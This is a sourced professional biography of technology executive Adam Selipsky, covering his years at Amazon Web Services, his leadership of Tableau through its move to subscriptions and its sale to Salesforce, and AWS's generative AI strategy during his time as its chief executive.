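# Adam Selipsky: a professional biography

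## Education and the first eleven years at Amazon Web Services, to 2016

Adam Selipsky, an American technology executive, was a vice president of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, from 2005 to September 2016. He became president and chief executive of Tableau, a maker of data-analysis software, on 16 September 2016. He returned to AWS on 17 May 2021 and became its chief executive that July. Fortune (2024) reported in May 2024 that Matt Garman would replace him. The investment firm KKR appointed him an adviser on technology and AI in September 2025. Since 10 June 2026 he has been chief executive of Helix Digital Infrastructure, a company that KKR created to build data centres and power supply for AI.

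### Before Amazon

Selipsky was born in South Africa and grew up in Lake Forest Park, near Seattle, according to a May 2021 Seattle Times profile republished by the newsletter Last Week in AWS. He attended Lakeside School, a private school in Seattle, studied government at Harvard, and finished an MBA at Harvard Business School in 1993. Andy Jassy, who later ran AWS and managed Selipsky there, finished the same MBA four years after him. Geoff Colvin (2022) pointed out in *The CEO of Amazon Web Services likes to hire people...* that little of Selipsky's education involved technology.

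His first job after business school was at Mercer Management Consulting, a strategy firm now called Oliver Wyman. He worked there from 1993 to 1999, according to Tableau's *2017 Proxy Statement* (2017), and held the rank of principal. He then spent six years at RealNetworks, a Seattle company that sold software and services for streaming audio and video. His last post there was vice president for RealPlayer, the company's media player, and SuperPass, its video subscription service. He therefore joined Amazon with experience selling an internet subscription service but no training as an engineer.

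### What AWS was in 2005

Cloud computing means renting computing power, storage and software over the internet and paying by use. Under the older arrangement, a company with a website bought and housed the machines that held its files and ran its programs, and employed people to maintain them. In the cloud, the provider keeps the machines in its data centres and meters how much storage and how many hours of computing each customer uses. Jeff Barr, who promoted AWS to software developers, compared the metering to "a water bill or a phone bill" in the trade magazine Baseline.

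AWS had almost none of this to sell when Selipsky arrived. A timeline in John Foley's InformationWeek report *Chief Of The Year* (2008) has only two entries before 2006: a queue for messages passing between programs, which Amazon was still testing, and Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Simple Storage Service, or S3, went on sale in March 2006 and brought AWS its first revenue, according to the technology news site GeekWire. Before S3, companies bought storage hardware and maintained it in their own data centres. S3 let them keep data on Amazon's equipment and pay for the capacity they used, which Barb Darrow (2016), in *This Amazon Cloud Exec Is Leaving*, called a groundbreaking alternative. Elastic Compute Cloud, or EC2, which rents out servers by the hour, followed in August 2006.

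Much of Selipsky's early work was explaining why a bookseller should sell cloud services. TechRadar's *AWS CEO* quotes him recalling in 2021 how often people had asked him what the cloud had to do with selling books. In an early interview, Computerwoche's *Computing in the cloud*, one of his answers was to trace the business back to 2000, when Amazon let outside merchants sell through its site. In 2002 it let developers write programs that drew on its product database, and the infrastructure services grew out of that.

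He gave a more technical answer in a March 2009 talk at Amazon's headquarters, which Gregory Huang covered in Xconomy's *How to Turn Cloud Computing Into Big Business*. Selipsky explained that 200 to 300 separate online components work together to produce the page for a Harry Potter book. Amazon had spent years making those components independent enough to handle sudden rushes of demand, and it could sell the same capability to other companies. Matt Day's *Amazon names new cloud unit chief after Jassy is promoted to CEO* (2021) described him as often the public face of AWS in this period.

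### His job at AWS

Selipsky was one of the first vice presidents AWS hired, according to the March 2021 email in which Jassy announced his return. Jassy added that Selipsky had run sales, marketing and support for eleven years and the AWS platform services "for a spell". Day compared the role to a chief operating officer's. The Tableau proxy statement gives Selipsky one title for the whole period, Vice President, Marketing, Sales and Support.

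Reports from the time show that Selipsky's job changed. Network Computing's *Amazon Says S3, Cloud Services On the Rise* (2008) gave his title in March 2008 as vice president of product management and developer relations, and the trade magazine eWeek still used that title in 2009. Huang listed his duties that year as developer support, product strategy and product management. So in the early years he worked on AWS's products as well as on selling them, though the later official biographies leave out the product work.

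Selipsky's LinkedIn profile, which eWeek summarised in 2016, describes a team that grew from fewer than 10 people to thousands. Colvin also credits him with creating the team that built AWS's first user interface. Early customers generally had to write programs that sent AWS commands to start a server or store a file, which kept out nearly everyone except developers. Foley reported in December 2008 that a web-based management console was due in 2009, and that console is probably the interface Colvin means.

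For years Amazon did not disclose AWS's revenue, so the public had to judge its progress from user figures given out by Selipsky and his colleagues. He told Network Computing in March 2008 that AWS had 330,000 developers and was adding 25,000 to 30,000 a quarter. A year later, Xconomy reported, he put the total at 490,000 customers at the end of 2008, up from 160,000 in the first quarter of 2006. If the two counts measure the same thing, growth had roughly doubled to more than 50,000 a quarter. Neither count is limited to paying customers. S3 opened only in March 2006, so the 160,000 must be mostly people who had signed up for Amazon's older developer tools. The number of objects (stored files) in S3 is better evidence of use, because customers paid to store them. It rose from over 5 billion in early 2007 to over 14 billion a year later and over 64 billion in 2009.

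Large companies were harder to win as customers than small ones. ArnoldIT's *Amazon and Cloud Computing* (2008) reprints parts of an interview in which Selipsky said that small companies and start-ups accounted for most of the early usage because they tolerated more risk. AWS had expected meaningful adoption by big companies to take several years, but their interest came sooner. He also said customers wanted to know that "we're never going to lose the data". Stephen Arnold, who ran the site, thought such absolute language unwise in such a young market and pointed to two Amazon outages within the previous week. Outages are not the same as data loss, but a company deciding whether to move its main systems would have worried about both. Selipsky told eWeek in 2009 that AWS's greatest competition was probably "the disk drive on the server", meaning the habit of owning machines.

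### Low prices, payment by use and no contracts

When Colvin asked Selipsky in 2022 about the unorthodox decisions that had helped launch AWS, Selipsky began with price. New technology often starts out expensive and gets cheaper as the maker grows and each unit costs less to produce. AWS instead decided to charge from the start as if its services "were already successful", and counted on growth to bring its costs down. Customers also paid only for what they used, with no required long-term contract or minimum commitment.

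That is a successful executive's account, given sixteen years after the event, but evidence from the time supports some of it. In the 2009 talk, Selipsky said that AWS wanted to "level the playing field" with prices anyone could afford, and that it lowered prices whenever its own costs fell. Huang noted that Selipsky gave no specifics, and added that Amazon charged about 10 cents per server per hour. Todd Fasullo, director of operations at the software company Smartsheet, told the same audience that there was no sales negotiation or long-term contract, and that S3 cost a twentieth of what his hosting provider would have charged. Fasullo was hardly a neutral witness, since he was speaking at Amazon's headquarters beside an Amazon executive, but anyone could easily check the contract terms. It is harder to establish whether AWS sold at a loss in its first years, because Amazon published no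 separate results for it until 2015.

Because AWS required no contract, engineers could also start projects on it without asking the purchasing department. James Staton, an analyst at Forrester Research, told Baseline that people could use AWS "without anyone's authority" and pay with a credit card. A small sales team could therefore serve hundreds of thousands of accounts, most of them without negotiation.

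Paying by the hour could save a customer money even at a high hourly price, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company needs 100 servers for the 4 busiest hours of the day and 20 servers for the other 20 hours, or 800 server-hours in all. If it buys, it has to own 100 servers to handle the peak. At $1.20 a day each to own and run, or 5 cents an hour, they cost $120 a day. Renting costs twice as much per hour, 10 cents, but only $80 a day, because the company pays only for the 800 server-hours it uses.

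| Daily load (invented figures) | Server-hours used | Cost of owning 100 servers | Cost of renting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 servers for 4 hours, 20 for the rest | 800 | $120 | $80 |
| 100 servers all day | 2,400 | $120 | $240 |

Renting is a third cheaper for the uneven load, because owned servers would sit idle two-thirds of the time, but it costs twice as much for the steady load. At these prices, buying is cheaper for a company that would keep its own machines busy more than half the time. On cost alone, the case for the cloud therefore depended on how uneven or unpredictable a customer's demand was.

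Web start-ups had exactly that kind of demand. Picnik, a photo-editing site with 16 employees, had a daily peak seven times its daily low, its co-founder Mike Harrington said at the 2009 event. Animoto, which turned customers' photos into videos, went from 50 servers to more than 3,500 within a few days of linking its service to Facebook, according to Seattle Business. No company of that size could have bought and installed the machines in time. Selipsky scorned "private clouds", in which a company runs cloud-style software on its own servers, for the same reason. He told eWeek that they offered only "fauxlasticity". The company can share out its machines more flexibly, but it cannot use more than it has bought.

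### Whose decisions they were

Selipsky said "we" throughout when he described these choices to Colvin, and the other accounts give no reason to credit him alone. Fortune (2015) credits Jassy with the idea of renting out Amazon's infrastructure and with the memo that pitched it. Foley also wrote that Jassy conceived the business model, after Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and then its chief executive, asked him for a business plan in 2003, two years before Selipsky joined. In Foley's account, Charlie Bell led the technical side, Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, made the case to customers' technical staff, and Selipsky was the liaison to the developers who had signed up. All three reported to Jassy. Amazon objected when InformationWeek proposed to single out one of them for an award.

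The sources credit Selipsky personally with the marketing, sales and support organisation and the team behind the user interface. The pricing was the work of the AWS leadership as a group. He was a senior member of that group before the first service went on sale, and his product duties make it likely that he took part in the pricing decisions, but none of these sources credits him with any particular one.

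### The size of AWS when he left

Fast-growing companies often state their size as an annual revenue run rate, which is the latest quarter's revenue multiplied by four. Darrow reported AWS sales of nearly $2.9 billion for the second quarter of 2016, a run rate of about $11.6 billion. For a growing company, the run rate reflects current size better than a full-year total, which includes earlier, smaller quarters. It can mislead when sales are seasonal or have begun to fall, because the latest quarter may not be typical.

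In 2008, Amazon counted AWS's revenue in an "other" category, together with web hosting for retailers and co-branded credit cards. Seattle Business put the whole category at $542 million for the year. AWS's revenue in 2016 was $12.2 billion, according to Last Week in AWS, so it had grown at least 22-fold in eight years.

AWS had also become very profitable. In the second quarter of 2015 it made $391 million on revenue of $1.82 billion, according to CRN's *Andy Jassy*, or about 21 cents per dollar of sales. A year later, by Darrow's figures, it made $863 million, or about 30 cents per dollar. Those margins are consistent with Selipsky's account that growth would eventually justify low prices, but they can't be used to determine how much the early prices cost Amazon.

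In April 2016 Amazon gave Jassy the title of chief executive of AWS, which Ramel (2016) reported recognized a role he already had. Day wrote that Selipsky, like Garman, had been widely seen as Jassy's likely successor. That August Amazon confirmed that Selipsky was leaving, and in September he went to run Tableau, also in Seattle. AWS's run rate was then $13 billion, according to GeekWire.

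## Chief executive of Tableau, 2016 to 2021

Tableau sold software that lets people turn data into charts without programming. A user connects it to a spreadsheet or database and drags, for example, "sales" and "region" onto a blank page. The software converts this into a database query and draws the result as a chart or map. Christian Chabot and his co-founders had started the company in 2003 to sell technology from Stanford University. Its main products were Tableau Desktop, for people who build charts, and Tableau Server, which let a whole organisation use those charts. Tableau Online was a version of Server that Tableau ran for its customers.

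### Why Chabot gave way to an outsider

Tableau was still growing quickly in the summer of 2016. Clancy (2016), in *Tableau Just Enlisted This Former Amazon Exec as Its New CEO*, reported that the company had 46,000 customers at the end of June, including 3,900 added that quarter. It also closed 332 deals worth more than $100,000 each in the quarter, 42% more than a year earlier.

In February 2016 Tableau reported a sharp slowdown in licence revenue growth, and its shares lost about half their value, falling to around $41. Microsoft was also undercutting Tableau on price. Jim Hare, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said in Bloomberg's *New Tableau CEO Seeks Smoother Sales With Subscription Push* (2017) that customers wanted to know why Tableau charged $2,000 for a licence when Microsoft charged $10 a month, even though the products differed.

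Chabot said he was stepping down because Selipsky was the right person for the next stage of growth. Backaitis (2016) noted in *Tableau Shake-Up* that on his call with investors Chabot did not mention how badly the shares had done. Constellation Research's *Tableau Shakes Up Its Leadership, But Questions Remain* (2016) directly linked the change to the poor results and the falling share price. Charles King, an analyst quoted in *Tableau Software Hires Former AWS Exec as CEO* (Taft, 2016), thought some shareholders probably wanted either a bold move or a buyer for the company, and he saw the appointment as the bold move.

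These explanations are compatible. Tableau wanted more business from large companies, and Selipsky had spent eleven years selling cloud services at AWS. The fall in Tableau's share price gave the directors a reason to look outside the company. These accounts don't establish whether the directors pressed Chabot to step down, and he stayed on as chairman.

Selipsky's first quarterly results were disappointing, though he had run the company for only the last two weeks of the quarter. Revenue rose 21% to $206.1 million, but analysts had expected $213.8 million, and the shares fell more than 10%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tableau shares plunge as third-quarter revenues miss forecast* (2016). He told investors that Tableau had to serve bigger enterprises better and would move to subscriptions as aggressively as its customers wanted.

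### From perpetual to subscription licences

At the time, most of Tableau's licence revenue came from perpetual licences, which let customers use software indefinitely for a single upfront payment. Tableau's price included a year of maintenance (updates and technical support), which customers could then renew for an annual fee. A subscription licence lets customers use the software only while they pay a regular fee, which also covers maintenance.

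Selipsky told Bloomberg that he began the job by visiting some of his biggest customers. None was pressing for new features, but they wanted more flexible ways to buy. In April 2017 Tableau published monthly prices, while continuing to sell perpetual licences. The professional version of Desktop had cost $1,999 and was now available for $70 a month, GeekWire reported. Server had started at $10,000 for ten people and was now available for $35 a month. The price of Tableau Online hardly changed, going from $500 a year to $42 a month, because customers were already renting it.

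Suppose a customer buys the professional version of Desktop for one employee in January and keeps it for five years. The table uses Tableau's list prices, plus an invented fee of $400 a year (20% of the licence price) for renewing maintenance.

| Year | Perpetual: paid that year | Subscription: paid that year | Perpetual: total so far | Subscription: total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,999 | $840 | $1,999 | $840 |
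| 2 | $400 | $840 | $2,399 | $1,680 |
| 3 | $400 | $840 | $2,799 | $2,520 |
| 4 | $400 | $840 | $3,199 | $3,360 |
| 5 | $400 | $840 | $3,599 | $4,200 |

Tableau receives 58% less in the first year, catches up during the fourth, and is $601 ahead after the fifth.

The same totals apply to a seller's annual revenue. If it signs one such customer every January, its revenue in the fourth year is the newest customer's first payment plus that year's payments from the three older customers, which comes to $3,199 with perpetual licences and $3,360 with subscriptions. Annual revenue from subscriptions is therefore lower than from perpetual licences for three years and then higher.

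Accounting rules made the early drop steeper. Until 2018 Tableau counted the price of a perpetual licence as revenue on delivery, but spread the price of a subscription over its term. On these figures, a perpetual licence sold on 31 December added about $1,600 to that year's revenue, while a subscription sold the same day added almost nothing. Costs did not fall to match, because salespeople earned commission on both.

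The example also assumes that nobody cancels. A subscriber who leaves after two years has paid $1,680, less than the old licence price, which is why Selipsky called subscriptions "a risk-reduction program for customers". Subscriptions also made big orders easier to approve, because at list prices 1,000 users cost $840,000 in the first year instead of $2 million. Tableau's success with subscriptions depended on renewals, and in the year to September 2018 customers renewed more than 90% of expiring contracts by value.

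Tableau was catching up with its industry when it moved to subscriptions. Adobe and Microsoft had started years before, and Hare called Tableau "late to the game". Tableau (2017) reported that in early 2016, before Selipsky joined, subscriptions and similar contracts already made up 12% of licence bookings, the value of the licences that customers sign up for in a period. Under him, subscriptions became the main way Tableau sold its software.

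### Revenue and losses

The figures below come from Tableau's *Form 10-K* for 2018, its annual report to the US securities regulator. The last column includes term licences, which run for a fixed period.

| Year | Revenue | Licence revenue | Net loss | Subscription and term share of licence revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $826.9m | $481.7m | $144.4m | 10% |
| 2017 | $877.1m | $429.2m | $185.6m | 28% |
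| 2018, old accounting rules | $982.9m | $498.1m | $277.2m | 63% |
| 2018, new accounting rules | $1,155.4m | $555.6m | $77.0m | not stated |

Revenue growth fell from 27% in 2016 to 6% in 2017, much as the worked example would predict, and recovered to 12% in 2018. Customers switched to subscriptions faster than Tableau had planned. It had forecast that subscriptions would make up to 35% of sales in 2017, but they reached 45% of licence bookings in the third quarter. As a result, revenue missed analysts' forecasts, and the shares dropped from $82.17 to $70.27 in under a week, according to Subscription Insider's *Despite Solid Growth, Tableau Stock Drops After Company Posts Q3 Results* (2017). Thomas Walker, the finance chief, told investors that faster progress was better "even if it results in lower near-term revenue and profitability".

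New accounting rules in 2018 made Tableau's results look better by letting it count the licence part of a term contract as revenue on delivery, even if the customer paid over several years. Tableau (2019) announced that revenue had passed $1 billion, but under the old rules it would not have, and the loss would have been more than three times as large. Annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of all subscription and maintenance contracts in force, is a better guide to growth in these years because it leaves out one-off licence sales. It rose 41% in 2018, to $840.9 million.

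Delayed revenue caused only part of the losses. Between 2016 and 2018, annual revenue under the old accounting rules rose by $156 million, while operating expenses rose by $262 million, mostly because Tableau hired more people in sales and development. Its operations still brought in more cash than they used in all three years. Tableau paid its staff partly in shares, which was an expense of $239 million in 2018 but used no cash.

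The figure of 84% that Tableau reported for the first quarter of 2019 is a share of licence bookings, though it is sometimes given as the subscription share of that year's revenue. In the quarter's results, Selipsky gave "our mix at 84 percent" without saying what it was a mix of (Tableau, 2019). In the equivalent announcement a year earlier, he called the figure, then 59%, the "ratable license bookings mix", meaning the share from licences whose revenue the company traditionally spread over time (Tableau, 2018). The subscription share of revenue must have been much lower than 84%, because subscriptions supplied only $510 million of the $902 million in annual recurring revenue in March 2019, or 57%, and that total excludes new perpetual licences.

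Tableau also began to add AI features under Selipsky. Rivals were using machine learning to find patterns in data and describe them in plain English, and he told Bloomberg in 2017 that Tableau was working on this too. That year Tableau bought ClearGraph, a start-up whose software let people query data in ordinary language. In February 2019 it released Ask Data, which answered typed questions with charts.

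### Working methods, and a message to staff

Selipsky brought some of Amazon's practices to Tableau. Adriana Gil Miner, formerly Tableau's senior vice president of marketing, recalled that he asked for six-page memos and draft news releases for new proposals. Writing the news release first makes the proposer explain what a product would do for customers before anyone builds it. Gil Miner said that most executives read the summary of a document, but that Selipsky read all of it and corrected the grammar.

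She also credited him with faster hiring and lower operating costs. The savings must have been in particular processes, because total operating expenses grew 30% between 2016 and 2018. Francois Ajenstat, the chief product officer, partly attributed the success of the subscription change to Selipsky's "customer empathy". Both had worked under Selipsky, so their assessments are not independent.

In 2017 Selipsky emailed employees to denounce President Donald Trump's ban on immigration from seven mainly Muslim countries. He wrote that he "might well not be here today" if his grandparents had been unable to flee Eastern Europe between the world wars. He said the national values at stake were "tolerance, collaboration, inclusion, and respect".

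### The sale to Salesforce

On 10 June 2019 Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, agreed to buy Tableau entirely with its own shares, giving Tableau's shareholders 1.103 Salesforce shares for each of theirs. Selipsky said the founders, board and management team all agreed the sale was the best way forward, TechCentral.ie reported. Tableau was Salesforce's largest purchase up to then, at more than twice the $6.5 billion it had paid for the software company MuleSoft in 2018. The deal closed on 1 August 2019.

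The two published prices measure different things. Bloomberg valued Tableau's shares at $15.33 billion, using Salesforce's closing price on 7 June. Salesforce (2019) announced an enterprise value of $15.7 billion, which is the value of a company's shares plus its debts minus its cash. Salesforce also used its average share price over three days. Tableau had about $1 billion in cash and investments and far less debt, so the enterprise value should have been lower. Salesforce probably counted more shares, including staff awards that had not yet turned into shares. The $15.3 billion figure is a better estimate of what existing shareholders stood to receive, though the final value depended on Salesforce's share price when the deal closed.

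How much Tableau's value rose under Selipsky depends on the starting date. Just before his appointment was announced, its shares traded at about $55, which made the company worth about $4.1 billion. Some accounts start from roughly $3 billion, which better fits the end of 2016, when the shares had slipped to about $42. The company's value rose 3.7-fold from $4.1 billion to $15.3 billion, so "fourfold" is roughly right. The share price rose only 3.2-fold, to about $178, because Tableau had issued more shares in the meantime.

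The premium Salesforce paid accounted for $53 of the $123 gain per share, or 43%. Tableau's shares had closed at about $125 on the last trading day before the announcement, and the offer was 42% above that price. The $125 may already have included some hope of a bid, because Google had agreed to buy Looker, a smaller analytics company, the week before the announcement. When trading opened after the announcement, Tableau's shares rose 34.1% and Salesforce's fell 4.5%, according to the Associated Press's *Salesforce buying Tableau Software in $15.7B all-stock deal* (2019).

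The rising market explains less of the gain. Over 2017 and 2018, the Nasdaq Composite, a broad index of US-listed shares, returned 25%, and Nasdaq's index of computing companies returned 42%, while Tableau's shares nearly tripled, from $42 to $120. Much of that rise was recovery from the collapse of February 2016, which Selipsky had no part in but which gave him a low starting point. The shares had ended 2015 at about $94, so an investor who held them from then until the end of 2018 made 27%, compared with 35% for the Nasdaq Composite.

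Tableau kept its name and operated separately within Salesforce, with Selipsky still its chief executive. In October 2020, Einstein Analytics, Salesforce's own data-analysis product, became part of Tableau. Tableau's 2018 annual report was its last as an independent company, so there are no comparable accounts for Selipsky's final two years. In March 2021, after Andy Jassy had recruited Selipsky to run AWS, Tableau named Mark Nelson as Selipsky's successor.

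## Chief executive of Amazon Web Services, 2021 to 2024

AWS needed a new chief executive because Andy Jassy was about to succeed Jeff Bezos as head of Amazon. Jassy told AWS employees on 23 March 2021 that he had chosen Selipsky, who returned on 17 May. Selipsky shadowed Jassy for several weeks and took over in early July, according to CRN's *AWS CEO Adam Selipsky's 'Double-Down' Plan To Drive Cloud Business Into The Stratosphere*.

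Many people had expected the job to go to Matt Garman, who had never left AWS. He ran its sales and marketing and had earlier led large engineering and product teams. Jassy explained the choice of Selipsky in a message to staff about the next handover, in May 2024. He wrote that several AWS leaders could have run the business in the long term but would benefit from a few more years under "a more seasoned CEO". He and Selipsky had agreed that Selipsky would probably stay for a few years and help prepare them. Jassy was writing in hindsight, but his account fits Garman's position in 2021, when Garman had spent 14 years on products and had moved to sales only the year before.

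Selipsky took over a business that had $45 billion in sales in 2020. Jassy estimated that less than 5% of the world's IT spending was in the cloud, so most potential customers had yet to move. Many were large, cautious companies that buy technology through consultants and resellers. Selipsky spent part of his first months meeting these partners and hired Ruba Borno from Cisco, the network equipment maker, to run the partner business. Forrest Danson of Deloitte, one of the partners, told CRN that Microsoft was already "in the inner workings" of such companies and that AWS faced a battle for them.

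### Growth from 2021 to 2024

AWS's annual revenue run rate was just over $54 billion in the first quarter of 2021, CRN's *Amazon Earnings* reported, and $100 billion in the first quarter of 2024. It grew by an average of about 23% a year over that period.

AWS never grew at that pace for long. Its run rate rose 37% in the first year, 16% in the second and 17% in the third. The quarterly figures below come from Amazon's published results (Amazon, 2022; Amazon, 2024). Growth excludes the effect of exchange rates, and operating margin is operating profit as a share of revenue.

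| Quarter | Revenue, $ billion | Growth on a year earlier | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2021 | 14.8 | 37% | 28% |
| Q3 2021 | 16.1 | 39% | 30% |
| Q4 2021 | 17.8 | 40% | 30% |
| Q1 2022 | 18.4 | 37% | 35% |
| Q2 2022 | 19.7 | 33% | 29% |
| Q3 2022 | 20.5 | 28% | 26% |
| Q4 2022 | 21.4 | 20% | 24% |
| Q1 2023 | 21.4 | 16% | 24% |
| Q2 2023 | 22.1 | 12% | 24% |
| Q3 2023 | 23.1 | 12% | 30% |
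| Q4 2023 | 24.2 | 13% | 30% |
| Q1 2024 | 25.0 | 17% | 38% |

AWS revenue for the first nine months of 2022 was $58.7 billion, 32% higher than a year earlier, but growth was already slowing during that period. Revenue fell by $24 million from the fourth quarter of 2022 to the first quarter of 2023, but the first quarter was two days shorter, so revenue per day rose by about 2%. Growth reached its low point of 12% in the middle of 2023, the slowest rate since Amazon began to report AWS separately, according to Fox Business' *Amazon Web Services CEO says AI will 'be used for tremendous good'*.

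Profit recovered faster than revenue. AWS's operating profit in the first quarter of 2024 was $9.4 billion, up 84% from a year earlier and more than 60% of Amazon's total. Quarterly revenue rose by $3.7 billion over the same period, while operating expenses fell by $0.6 billion.

Microsoft gained market share while Selipsky ran AWS. Synergy Research Group estimated that in late 2021 AWS had 33% of spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 20% and Google 10%. GeekWire reported that when Selipsky left in 2024, Synergy's estimates were 31%, 25% and 11%. AWS was still the largest provider, but it had grown slightly more slowly than the market.

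### Cost optimisation

Amazon attributed the slowdown mainly to cost optimisation, or helping cloud customers cut their bills by using fewer or cheaper resources. In October 2022, with the economy uncertain, finance chief Brian Olsavsky told analysts that more AWS customers were trying to control their costs, according to M+E Connections' *AWS Provided Another Boost For Amazon In Q3*.

Invented numbers show how much revenue AWS can lose this way. Suppose a customer rents 100 servers around the clock at 10 cents an hour each, which costs $7,200 over a 30-day month. It finds that 30 of them do useful work for only 200 hours a month and switches them off the rest of the time. The bill falls by $1,560, or 22%, and the customer loses nothing it needed. Its use of AWS then has to grow by 28% to bring the bill back to $7,200.

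A cut of this kind lowers AWS's year-on-year growth for four quarters, because each of those quarters is compared with one from before the cut. After that, both quarters in the comparison come after the cut. Growth could therefore pick up in 2024 even if no customer had reversed its cut.

In December 2022, Selipsky had given Colvin a general reason for helping customers spend less. He criticised companies that listen to customers until a pricing decision threatens the quarter's margins, and warned that a company unwilling to undercut its own sales would lose those sales to a rival. Jassy later praised AWS under Selipsky for making "the right long-term decision" at the expense of short-term revenue.

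The decision was probably easier than Jassy made it sound. AWS required no long-term contract, so many customers could switch off servers without asking, and AWS could do little to stop them whether or not it helped. SiliconANGLE's *Exclusive Q&A* (2023) described the slowdown as the flip side of letting customers scale up so quickly. A customer that had cut its bill with AWS's help also had less reason to move to Microsoft or Google. Neither Selipsky nor Jassy gave a figure for the revenue AWS gave up.

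The cuts lasted longer than the first optimistic statements implied. Jassy said in the second-quarter results for 2023 that growth had "stabilized" as customers turned to new projects, according to Converge Digest's *AWS sales top $22.1 billion in Q2, up 12% YoY*. That December, Selipsky told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by the Daily Journal, that AWS was further through the process "but it's not over yet".

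AWS also cut its own costs. When Amazon began laying off about 10,000 people in late 2022, AWS lost few if any jobs, and one of its senior executives expected to add staff in 2023. But in March 2023 Amazon announced about 9,000 more job cuts, and AWS was among the main divisions affected. The smaller workforce probably contributed to the later fall in operating expenses.

### Preserving Ukraine's data

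After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, AWS helped the Ukrainian government copy essential records to the cloud so that they would survive if buildings in Ukraine were destroyed. AWS sent Snowballs, rugged storage devices that customers fill with data on site. Amazon reported that by October 2022 the devices had helped secure and transfer more than 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes) of data, including state registries and education records. Sending that much data over a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection would take about two and a half years. Selipsky told GeekWire in 2024 that the work was among the highlights of his time in charge.

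### Bedrock, Anthropic and Amazon Q

The release of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 set off a race in generative AI, which produces content such as text, images and code on request. Some critics thought AWS was late to the race, but Selipsky disputed this. AWS had sold older kinds of AI for years, and in October 2022 it had made servers with Trainium, its own chip for training AI, generally available. Amazon advertised savings of up to 50% over comparable servers with graphics processors, the chips most AI developers used.

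Selipsky divided the business into three layers. The bottom layer is computing power for training and running models, on Nvidia's chips or Amazon's own. The middle layer is foundation models, large AI models trained on broad data, on which customers can build many applications. The top layer is finished applications, such as a programming assistant.

Amazon Bedrock belongs to the middle layer. AWS announced it in April 2023 and opened it to all customers that September. It lets companies use models from several developers, and adapt some of them with their own data, without running the servers themselves. A hotel chain, for example, could test two models on the same customer complaints and keep the one that drafts better replies. Amazon reported that "tens of thousands of organizations" were using Bedrock by early 2024.

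In June 2023, between Bedrock's announcement and its general release, AWS committed $100 million to a centre that would help businesses use generative AI. Fortune (2023) pointed out that this was a small sum for a business that had $80 billion in revenue the year before. Selipsky responded to such comparisons by saying that companies were only "three steps" into a 10-kilometre race.

Amazon spent far more on Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In September 2023 it announced an investment of up to $4 billion, starting with $1.25 billion. Fortune (2024) reported that Amazon added the remaining $2.75 billion in March 2024. Anthropic in turn made AWS its main cloud provider, agreed to train and run models on Amazon's chips, and offered its models through Bedrock.

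Some of Amazon's investment in Anthropic was likely to come back as payments for computing. The agreement also gave AWS a demanding user for its chips, and Selipsky told the Associated Press that Anthropic's engineers would help AWS improve them. Google had also invested in Anthropic, and the interviewer asked whether the start-up had become part of a proxy war between Google and Amazon. Selipsky said it had not. He acknowledged that the relationship was not exclusive but said that most of Anthropic's computing would run on AWS.

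Amazon Q, an assistant for businesses, belongs to the top layer. Selipsky announced it at AWS's annual conference in Las Vegas in late November 2023, and it became generally available the following spring. One version writes, tests and corrects software. Another answers employees' questions by searching their company's documents and databases, which a public chatbot cannot normally access.

The early evidence for Q's usefulness came from Amazon and its customers. The telecoms company BT gave the programming version to 1,200 engineers, and it generated more than 100,000 lines of code in four months. That is a modest 85 or so lines per engineer, if all of them had it from the start. Amazon also reported that Q automated about 12% of the repetitive and time-consuming work of the engineers who used it. That would be more significant if accurate, but Amazon did not explain how the figure was measured.

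Jassy attributed the faster growth in early 2024 to demand for AI and to companies again modernising their older systems. Amazon's quarterly accounts did not separate AI revenue from the rest, so outsiders could not tell how much each had contributed.

### The case for many models

Selipsky mainly argued that no single generative AI model would win. He told the Associated Press that it was "just not realistic" to expect one company to supply all the world's models. He thought customers would need different models for different jobs and, because the technology was so young, would have to experiment to find the right ones. In SiliconANGLE's *A re:Invent exclusive* (2023), he said adaptability would decide who succeeded. A company that built everything around one model in 2023 might have to rebuild when a better one appeared.

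At least one large customer agreed. LexisNexis, a legal information company, was using Anthropic's models in a product that drafts briefs and summarises court decisions. Its chief technology officer, Jeff Reihl, told Fortune (2023) that LexisNexis would pick whichever model solved a specific problem with the best performance, accuracy and price. The company had begun working with Anthropic before Amazon's investment.

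The argument also suited AWS commercially. If customers use several models through Bedrock, AWS gets business whichever model is ahead, and it can also sell them storage and other services. Customers who settle on a single developer may follow it to another cloud, and in 2023 the best-known developer, OpenAI, was closely tied to Microsoft. AWS also lacked a leading model of its own. It had a family called Titan, and when the Associated Press asked about a rumoured larger model, Selipsky promised "multiple iterations" of Amazon's models. But when Amazon reported its results in April 2024, it called Anthropic's Claude 3 models "the best performing models in the world right now".

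AWS had favoured a wide choice of services long before ChatGPT, and Bedrock's list grew to include models from Meta, Mistral AI and Cohere as well as Anthropic and Amazon. But OpenAI's models were not on Bedrock while Selipsky ran AWS, so customers who wanted them had to go elsewhere.

### AI risk and his government roles

Selipsky talked about AI mainly as an opportunity. He said in Axios' *Amazon Web Services CEO Adam Selipsky spreads his AI bets* (2023) that it would bring a "reinvention" of almost every application that AWS customers ran. On Fox Business in October 2023, he predicted that people would use it "for tremendous good".

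Selipsky made his clearest statement on risk in the Associated Press interview that December, when the reporter asked about safeguards. He called responsible AI "incredibly important" and said Amazon had published principles for it. He also mentioned the cards AWS publishes describing what each of its AI services is for and how AWS trained the model. He thought many of the answers would have to be "multilateral solutions", worked out by cloud companies, model developers, governments and academics together. He did not say which dangers worried him most or name any law he wanted. His position amounted to support for openness and cooperation, which would have committed AWS to little beyond what it was already doing.

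Selipsky represented Amazon at the White House on 21 July 2023, when President Joe Biden announced voluntary commitments by seven AI companies. The official record, *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence* (Office of the Federal Register, 2023), identifies him as one of the company leaders Biden referred to. The White House attendance list in *Pool Reports of July 21, 2023* (Smith, 2023) also includes him, with representatives of Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

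According to Biden in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the companies promised to test their systems before release and publish the results, protect their models against cyber threats, label AI-generated content, root out bias, and strengthen privacy. The commitments had no legal force, and Biden said in the same speech that managing the risks would require new laws and regulation.

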